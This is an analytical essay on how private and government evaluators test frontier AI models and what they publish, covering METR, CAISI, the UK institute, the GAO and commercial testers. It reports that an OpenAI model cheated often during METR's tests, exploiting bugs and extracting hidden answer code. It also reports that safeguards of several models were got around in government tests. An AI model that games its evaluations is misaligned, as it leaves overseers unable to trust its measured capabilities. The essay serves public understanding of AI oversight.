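# Do Private AI Evaluators Improve Public Information About Frontier AI Capabilities?

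## What would it take for a private evaluator to improve public information?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model questions or tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Companies, governments and nonprofits run such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. The newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all meet that definition.

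A private evaluator's results matter because outsiders have little other information. Brundage and colleagues point out that the details of how companies build, test and safeguard AI systems remain largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Public information here means what a person with no special access can find out and check about a model's capabilities. A private evaluator with expert staff and deep access adds nothing to it if its findings stay confidential or repeat what others would have published anyway.

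### Who tests frontier models

Developers test their models in-house and often publish some of the results at release in a system card, their own report on a model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers a family of three models, of which Sol is the flagship. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities on its own scale, the Preparedness Framework. It treated all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judged that none reached High in AI self-improvement.

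The main government institutes that test frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had been renamed CAISSI by late October 2026. AISI tested how well GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could carry out cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

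Private evaluators are organizations outside both government and the developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. The for-profit evaluators include Vals AI, Scale AI and, since September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture as the first embedded partnership in the field. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator has access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies.

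A third-party evaluation is a test by anyone other than the developer, so AISI, METR and Accenture all conduct them. Some writers use the term more strictly. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reserves "third party" for independent evaluators and counts those under contract to a developer as second parties. Some reformers also want governments to license or designate private evaluators, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI companies. The public would not necessarily see their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and to the body that oversees the IVO.

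### One test, from access to reader

Anyone can test a model already on sale, but an earlier test requires the developer to grant pre-release access. Outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR the final model and what METR calls a "railfree" version, both through a software connection. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software, along with updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

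The tasks came from METR's own benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the tester runs it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Earlier evaluations often used no harness. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), testers used to prompt a model much as a chatbot user would. METR ran Sol in a ReAct harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Changing the harness can change the score, and METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model breaks the rules.

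METR expresses its score as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR takes the model's average success rate on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape as the tasks get longer. Such a curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. To locate h with any precision, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some longer ones that it usually fails.

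METR had trouble with this step when it evaluated Sol. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's score depended on how METR counted these attempts.

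| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

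Before METR could publish, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review concerned confidentiality only, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Such a right makes selective publication possible, in which favourable results are published and others are not. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that four developers shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of the same spring without requiring approval of the text.

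Most readers learn of such a result second-hand. Transformer told its subscribers that the 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models, and explained how the figure changed if the cheating counted. The trade publication eWeek covered the story on 30 July, almost five weeks after METR's post. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the main caveat in the headline, where technical caveats rarely appear.

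### Five measures of improvement

Whether a report like this one improves public information depends on what counts as improvement. Five measures cover most of what readers need, and a report can improve on one without improving on the others.

Coverage is the range of models and capabilities with public results. It includes models that a developer uses internally but has not released, which outsiders cannot test without the developer's help.

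Accuracy depends on how close a published result comes to what the model can really do, and on whether the evaluator states the uncertainty honestly. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound was difficult to find because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

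A result is timely if it comes out while it can still affect a decision, such as a release, a purchase or a vote on a bill. Faster evaluations are often less accurate. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* allows one to two weeks for the institute's lightest, automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, and rates their accuracy as low. The institute's most thorough tests take several weeks. Yet outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, a policy researcher at the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

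A claim is checkable if an outsider can verify it or at least follow how the evaluator reached it. That requires details of the tasks, the harness, the scoring and the number of attempts. Developers' reports are uneven in the detail they give. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and found that each included some useful details that the others lacked.

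Reach is whether the people who could use a result hear of it and understand it. METR's time-horizon chart has found an audience among Wall Street investors, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* that it had "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community". Witkin argues that the chart is more popular than its quality warrants, because its tasks are unrealistic and METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of its peers.

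METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 increased coverage at the expense of verifiability. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. The evidence included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind a central estimate that its use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement for that figure. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder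 Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too.

### What would have come out anyway

A private report adds information only if nobody else would have published the same thing. Nobody can observe what the public would have known without the report, and no study has directly measured how much such a report adds. Researchers can only infer it from who else published on the subject, when they did so and whether they had a reason to.

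METR's verdict on Sol shows how little an evaluator can add to public information. METR judged that the model did not reach "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's own system card made the stronger claim that the model did not even reach "High", the level below. On that point, METR added an outsider's agreement but no new finding. Such agreement still has some value, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirming developers' claims among the purposes of third-party assessment, along with independent methods and extra expertise. The three conflicting time horizons are more likely to have added new information, because they came from METR's own tasks and scoring. OpenAI already knew of some misbehaviour, having shared internal incidents with METR, but how much of it the company would have told the public unprompted is unknown.

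A private evaluator is more likely to add to public information when the developer had a reason to stay silent. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. A company is unlikely to publish such a verdict on itself, although Anthropic did cooperate with the review. Evaluators may also add information by comparing rivals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which they are unlikely to have given one another.

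An evaluator's contribution also depends on what the developer would have published anyway, and when. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration inside the company. In responding to METR's November report, McCandlish announced that Anthropic would, in the coming weeks, publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. If Anthropic had already planned to do so, METR brought the news forward by a few weeks. If METR's work prompted the analysis, METR deserves credit for it as well as for its own report. An evaluator could also reduce public information, since a developer may publish less on a subject it expects an outsider to cover.

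### Does government testing dominate?

The order in which AI evaluators appeared does not support the assumption, common in discussions of what private evaluators add, that governments do most of the testing. According to TIME, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded what became METR that same year. It began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation with its present name in December 2023, which is why some accounts date it to 2023. The first model evaluation listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers GPT-4 and Claude and is dated 17 March 2023.

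The AI Security Institute says it began building its team in November 2023, eight months later, and the UK government partnered with METR when it began testing AI systems. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write testing guidelines. Private evaluators have multiplied since. TIME still described METR as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. By autumn 2026, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field had a few dozen organisations worldwide.

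There is also no good evidence that governments publish more than private evaluators. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academia and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The total pools the three groups, so it doesn't show which published the most, but it does rule out a record made up of only a handful of government reports. Developers also cite private evaluators' tests in their system cards. METR alone lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026, 12 in partnership with developers and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement.

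Government dominance is more plausible in pre-release testing of capabilities that bear on national security. AISI argues that state-backed evaluators can use security information that others lack, and that describing in detail how an attack might unfold often requires highly sensitive knowledge of potential attackers. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed. But the government lead is incomplete even here. SecureBio also tested Astra's biological capabilities before release, and state testers can lack access just as other testers can. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Transformer reports that AISI was then unable to verify whether OpenAI's final version had fixed the weakness. Leading in testing also doesn't guarantee leading in informing the public, since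 an institute can keep its results within government, and CAISI has stopped publishing its own.

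## What does government testing reveal, and what does it keep back?

CAISI tests models that the public cannot yet use. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 the department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the new agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. The parties also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan.

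All five agreements are voluntary. The Next Web reported that no law requires a developer to submit a model, that the companies can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI cannot delay or block a release. Still, developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards, so that it can test for dangerous skills in biology or hacking that the public version would not reveal.

### Over 40 evaluations, about five reports

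By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had never been released to the public, but it had published few of them. As of June 2026, NIST's list of the centre's news includes two joint pre-release tests with the UK institute (from when the US centre was still called the AI Safety Institute), an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a test of another Chinese model in November 2025, brings the total to five reports. The comparison with 40 is rough because one report can cover several models and the figure of 40 comes with no definition of what counts as one evaluation.

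All three reports since the centre took its new name in June 2025 are about Chinese models. The Action Plan helps to explain this because, according to NIST, it directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. CAISI's tasks also include assessing the capabilities of American systems, but NIST's description of that task does not mention publication.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what such a report can tell the public. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and CAISI needed no permission to test it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) dates the tests to April and the publication to 1 May. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Hong, a reporter at Digital Today, and combined the results into an overall measure of capability. On that measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the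 leading US models, though it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* lists mathematics, software engineering and natural science as its strongest subjects.

A lag in months is easier for a policymaker to use than a list of benchmark scores. An eight-month lag implies that V4 Pro performed in April 2026 roughly as well as the best American models had in August 2025. However, the figure depends on the choice of benchmarks, and the average can hide a much smaller gap in one subject and a larger one in another. In its earlier report, CAISI tested Kimi on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and found that it, the best Chinese model of its day, also trailed the American leaders. Two reports from the same tester, about half a year apart, help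 outsiders follow China's progress.

Private evaluators could have done much of this work, since they can download the same models. METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' help. CAISI's tests of unreleased American models are much harder to replace, because only a tester with the developer's permission could repeat them. The public has not seen the results of those tests, except for the two conducted jointly with the UK.

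### How CAISI stopped publishing

Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported in June that White House officials had ordered the page removed while they finished an executive order on AI. His article, syndicated in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed sources. They also said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the executive order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies, but no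 longer publicly.

The same sources described a struggle over who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, defended the centre and called for it to get more resources. Ramkumar did not report that officials had suppressed any particular finding, so the halt looks more like a change of policy than an attempt to hide one bad result.

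The halt was supposed to last only while the government implemented the order, but it was still in force in November. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The article, published on 8 November, gives no reason, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

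By then CAISI had no permanent leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the job of director in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department.

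Critics of that arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The Associated Press reported no interference with findings, but outsiders could not detect any because nothing has been published.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

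The June order, Executive Order 14409, led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported in August that the government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days in advance. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The text was still unavailable on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

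Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had by then sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

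The lawsuit produced little information. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first batch of documents was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

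On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives more detail, summarising the government's letter and its index of the records. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and claimed exemptions for confidential commercial information and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those claims. No later release of the framework has come to light.

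The index shows that the government was already approving early users of AI models during the summer. Of its 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from late June to mid-September, that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. But without the framework, an outsider who sees no government result for a new model cannot tell whether the government found nothing alarming, withheld its findings or never tested the model.

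### The UK institute publishes more but depends on American access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has told the public much more about American models, including the findings on GPT-5.5's hacking skills and its results on Claude Mythos Preview. It had already reported results for four language models from major companies in its account of its first lessons. It also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, which helps outsiders understand its methods and gives private evaluators a tool for their own tests.

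In September 2026 AISI reportedly lost some of its early access to American models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

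Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, but AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month, so the practice has not been uniform.

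The US government reportedly asked to go first, and AISI can still test a model once it is on sale. But a British finding that arrives after the release comes too late to influence it, and AISI may lose the chance to examine versions with weaker safeguards. The US government had also stopped its own testing centre, CAISI, from publishing. If the restriction on AISI continues, the public will lose AISI's early results without getting CAISI's.

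### The GAO needed nobody's permission

A public body can avoid the access problem by testing products that are already on sale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how criminals or terrorists could misuse commercial AI. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. They therefore could not prepare a special version or negotiate the terms.

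According to MeriTalk, the GAO chose four widely used American platforms from survey and web-traffic data. Investigators tested each platform once, randomly assigning two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about economic damage through the electrical grid. All four at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience, and asked experts whether the resulting plans would work. The GAO judged the plans largely viable but noted that a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms gave.

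The report includes the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a comparison between platforms. The GAO agreed on all three points. One trial is a weak measure of how often safeguards fail. If a platform's safeguards failed in only one attempt out of 20, a single test would still find a failure 5% of the time. The GAO's results show that each product's safeguards could fail against a determined user, but not how often they would.

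Anthropic also pointed out that the GAO did not measure how far the investigators would have got without a chatbot. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much more dangerous the chatbots made the investigators, a difference evaluators call "uplift". The baseline is especially important here because the investigators also used outside sources and expertise. OpenAI asked which details in the plans had come from ChatGPT. The GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information useful for an attack.

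The report is also hard to check, because the GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not disclose which platform faced which scenario. It came out on 18 November, well after the spring tests, and all four companies said their products had improved in the meantime. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind three responses that the company considered breaches of its policies. That claim comes from the developer and concerns a newer model, so it does not contradict the GAO's spring findings.

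The GAO published a finding about four American products during the months when CAISI published nothing. The GAO's method cannot replace CAISI's, because testers posing as customers see only released models with their safeguards on and would miss a hidden capability in an unreleased model.

### Why public evaluators publish or stay silent

Government testers work mainly for governments. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. The public can benefit from the same research, but an institute can fulfil that mission with a confidential briefing. The instruction for CAISI to publish covered only Chinese models, and the GAO was answering a request from a senator who wanted to make a public case for legislation.

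Even a legal duty to publish may not keep test results public. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which tests weapons independently of the programmes that buy them, must by law post its annual reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had moved its whole collection, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login for holders of Defense Department cards. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. Critics suspected that the department wanted to avoid scrutiny, since it had already cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. The case suggests that if CAISI had a legal duty to publish, someone would also have to be willing to enforce it.

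Political control gives evaluators another reason for caution. An administration that wants American companies to lead gains more from a report that Chinese models are eight months behind than from a report that an American model is dangerous, which could strengthen calls for regulation. CAISI's publication record fits that incentive, but it also has a more innocent explanation, since a report on a model that anyone can download discloses no American company's secrets. The record alone cannot show which mattered more. The order to stop is stronger evidence of political influence, because it came from White House officials and covered CAISI's model assessments in general. Two changes of director within months also give staff little reason to press for publication against the White House's wishes.

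The budget's effect on what CAISI publishes is less clear. With $10 million a year, CAISI has to choose between running another test and preparing the results of an old one for publication, which takes staff time and earns no income. But a small agency also needs visible work to defend its budget, and Ramkumar's sources thought that losing its public role had put CAISI's future in jeopardy. Outside help can let CAISI do more with its budget, and the private evaluator Scale AI has done work for it, but a contractor's findings may be no more public than CAISI's own.

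Voluntary access gives both public and private evaluators a conflict of interest, because a developer can refuse the next test if an evaluator publishes something damaging. A government has more leverage because it can threaten legislation or withhold contracts. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Developer pressure also doesn't explain CAISI's silence well, because the order came from within the government and OpenAI was lobbying for a stronger CAISI.

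The government may now see less need to publish, because it is encouraging companies to bring in outside testers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, told the Associated Press that such arrangements leave the role of government testing unclear.

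### The security case for secrecy

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A detailed report on how a model helped with an attack could serve as instructions for another. Even a brief finding that one model is unusually good at breaking into networks could help criminals choose a product or reveal to a rival state what American agencies have at their disposal. Semafor's article also argues that early testing gives the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, and that it would reasonably want to keep this advantage private. Secrecy may also improve the tests, because developers may share more with a tester who will not publish, and they cannot train a model to pass questions they have never seen.

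The Pentagon's argument about its weapons reports goes further. If an adversary can use AI to piece together many harmless documents, a long series of careful summaries could reveal something that no single summary does. This is a serious objection to routine publication, but it has no obvious limit and would justify withholding almost any record of a weakness, including records that buyers and legislators need to get the weakness fixed.

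Evaluators can publish a test's findings without publishing the details needed to repeat an attack. The GAO left out its prompts and attack details but reported the scenarios, the time limit, the outcome and the companies' objections. AISI's published results on GPT-5.5 went further in one respect by naming the model. The result of AISI's simulated network attack shows how capable the model is without teaching anyone to carry out a real attack.

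Readers must take more on trust when a tester publishes only a summary. The GAO withheld which platform faced which scenario, which made its findings safer but less useful to anyone choosing between the products. A tester could reduce the need for trust by giving the full evidence to a few cleared reviewers and publishing their opinion of it. It could also delay publication until the developer had fixed a weakness, which would protect users but make the information less timely.

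Security is a weaker reason to withhold the framework than to withhold test results. Car buyers and patients can learn how regulators test cars and approve medicines, as Semafor's article points out, and rules about who submits a model and when need not expose any weakness in it. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* also said that the government had no obligation to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Some of the seven pages may well contain sensitive details, but the government has told the plaintiff that it cannot safely separate out any part for release.

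## What do private evaluators gain by publishing, and what holds them back?

Private evaluators have to find their own income, while a government institute receives its budget whether or not it publishes. Donors, customers and officials judge private evaluators largely by their published work, so publishing can help them raise money. But a critical report may annoy the developer whose next model the evaluator wants to test, and customers don't need to buy results they can read for free.

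An evaluator's funding partly determines how it weighs these drawbacks. The main sources of income are donations, fees from developers, sales to businesses and government work. Few contracts are public, so the last two columns of this table are based partly on who orders the work.

| Income | Example | What it rewards | Who sees the results first | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
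| Donations | METR | Work that donors think serves the public | The evaluator, and the developer if the model is unreleased | The evaluator, and the developer if their agreement allows it |
| Fees from developers | Accenture at Anthropic | Findings that help the developer fix or defend its product | The developer | Usually the developer, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Sales to businesses | Vals AI | Comparisons that help customers choose a model | The evaluator, or the customer who ordered the test | The evaluator or that customer |
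| Government work | Scale AI | Tests of the risks that agencies care about | The evaluator and the agency | Depends on the agreement |

### Donations

Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to mid-August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The comparison exaggerates the growth if some of the new commitments run over several years. METR plans to spend the money on risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and research into whether AI is speeding up its own development, among other projects.

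METR refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Its present donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AISI, a government institute.

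Donations can pay for tests that no customer would order, such as whether a developer is losing control of its own AI agents. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, credits safety-minded funders with sustaining this work, but he also sees a political weakness. Many prominent evaluators share their funders with policy organisations that campaign for more evaluations, so opponents can accuse the campaigners of seeking business for evaluators backed by the same funders. Donors who worry about AI may also prefer worrying results, though Leicht gives no example of a donor changing a result.

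Donors probably don't see METR's results early. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Other nonprofits have also received more money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, doesn't need a developer's goodwill to pay its staff, but a change in one grantmaker's priorities could hurt it badly.

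### Fees from developers

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded assessment. CNBC reports that Anthropic said it did this because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

A developer that wants to fix weaknesses before release has good reason to pay for testing that finds them, but much less reason to publish the results. Paid testing can therefore be honest and still add little to public information. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards name the security company Gray Swan as an evaluator. Developers write these cards, so they choose which of Gray Swan's findings to include.

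The greater danger is an evaluator that can't afford to lose a client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They add that an evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer or later take a job there. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will "dry up".

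### Sales to businesses

Businesses that use AI want to know which model will do their work best, and Vals AI sells them evaluations. On 13 August 2026 it announced that it had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Vals AI's chief executive told CNBC that its staff had grown from eight to about 30 during the year. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* repeats the company's claim that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, which is hard to judge without the revenue figure.

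In *Investing in Vals*, Andreessen Horowitz explained the demand for private evaluation by arguing that a business that picks the wrong model can lose thousands of dollars in usage charges, as well as time and customer satisfaction. As an investor in Vals, the firm has an interest in making this demand sound large, but the argument is plausible. It also implies that evaluators have an incentive to be accurate, because a customer who follows a bad recommendation will eventually notice. Customers also want rival models compared, which an evaluator may be reluctant to do if it depends on cooperation from those models' developers.

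However, customers pay for answers to their own questions. Vals AI's benchmarks cover professional work in law, finance, engineering and medicine, according to the announcement summary in Plushcap's *Vals Series A always a higher peak*. A law firm has little reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Vals AI also keeps its test sets private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

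A company like Vals AI has reason to publish a ranking as advertising and sell the details. If investors in AI companies would pay for early results, it might also delay publishing the ranking. Nothing suggests that Vals AI works this way, but its investors will want it to grow enough to justify its valuation, and free reports bring in revenue only indirectly.

### Scale AI and the government's chemistry test

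Private and public testing overlap most clearly in Scale AI's partnership with CAISI, signed in February 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* called Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale AI's main business is supplying AI training data, so it may have to test its own customers' products.

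Under the original plan, the institute and Scale AI would design tests together, and developers of any size could then volunteer to have Scale AI test their models. Scale AI said developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute, so a developer could keep a bad result from both the government and the public. The government would avoid the cost of building its own testing operation.

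The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026, about 20 months later. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry after Scale AI asked which area of national security to start with. The agreement is for joint research, and neither side has mentioned a fee. But Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about, so DualChem is also a sales pitch.

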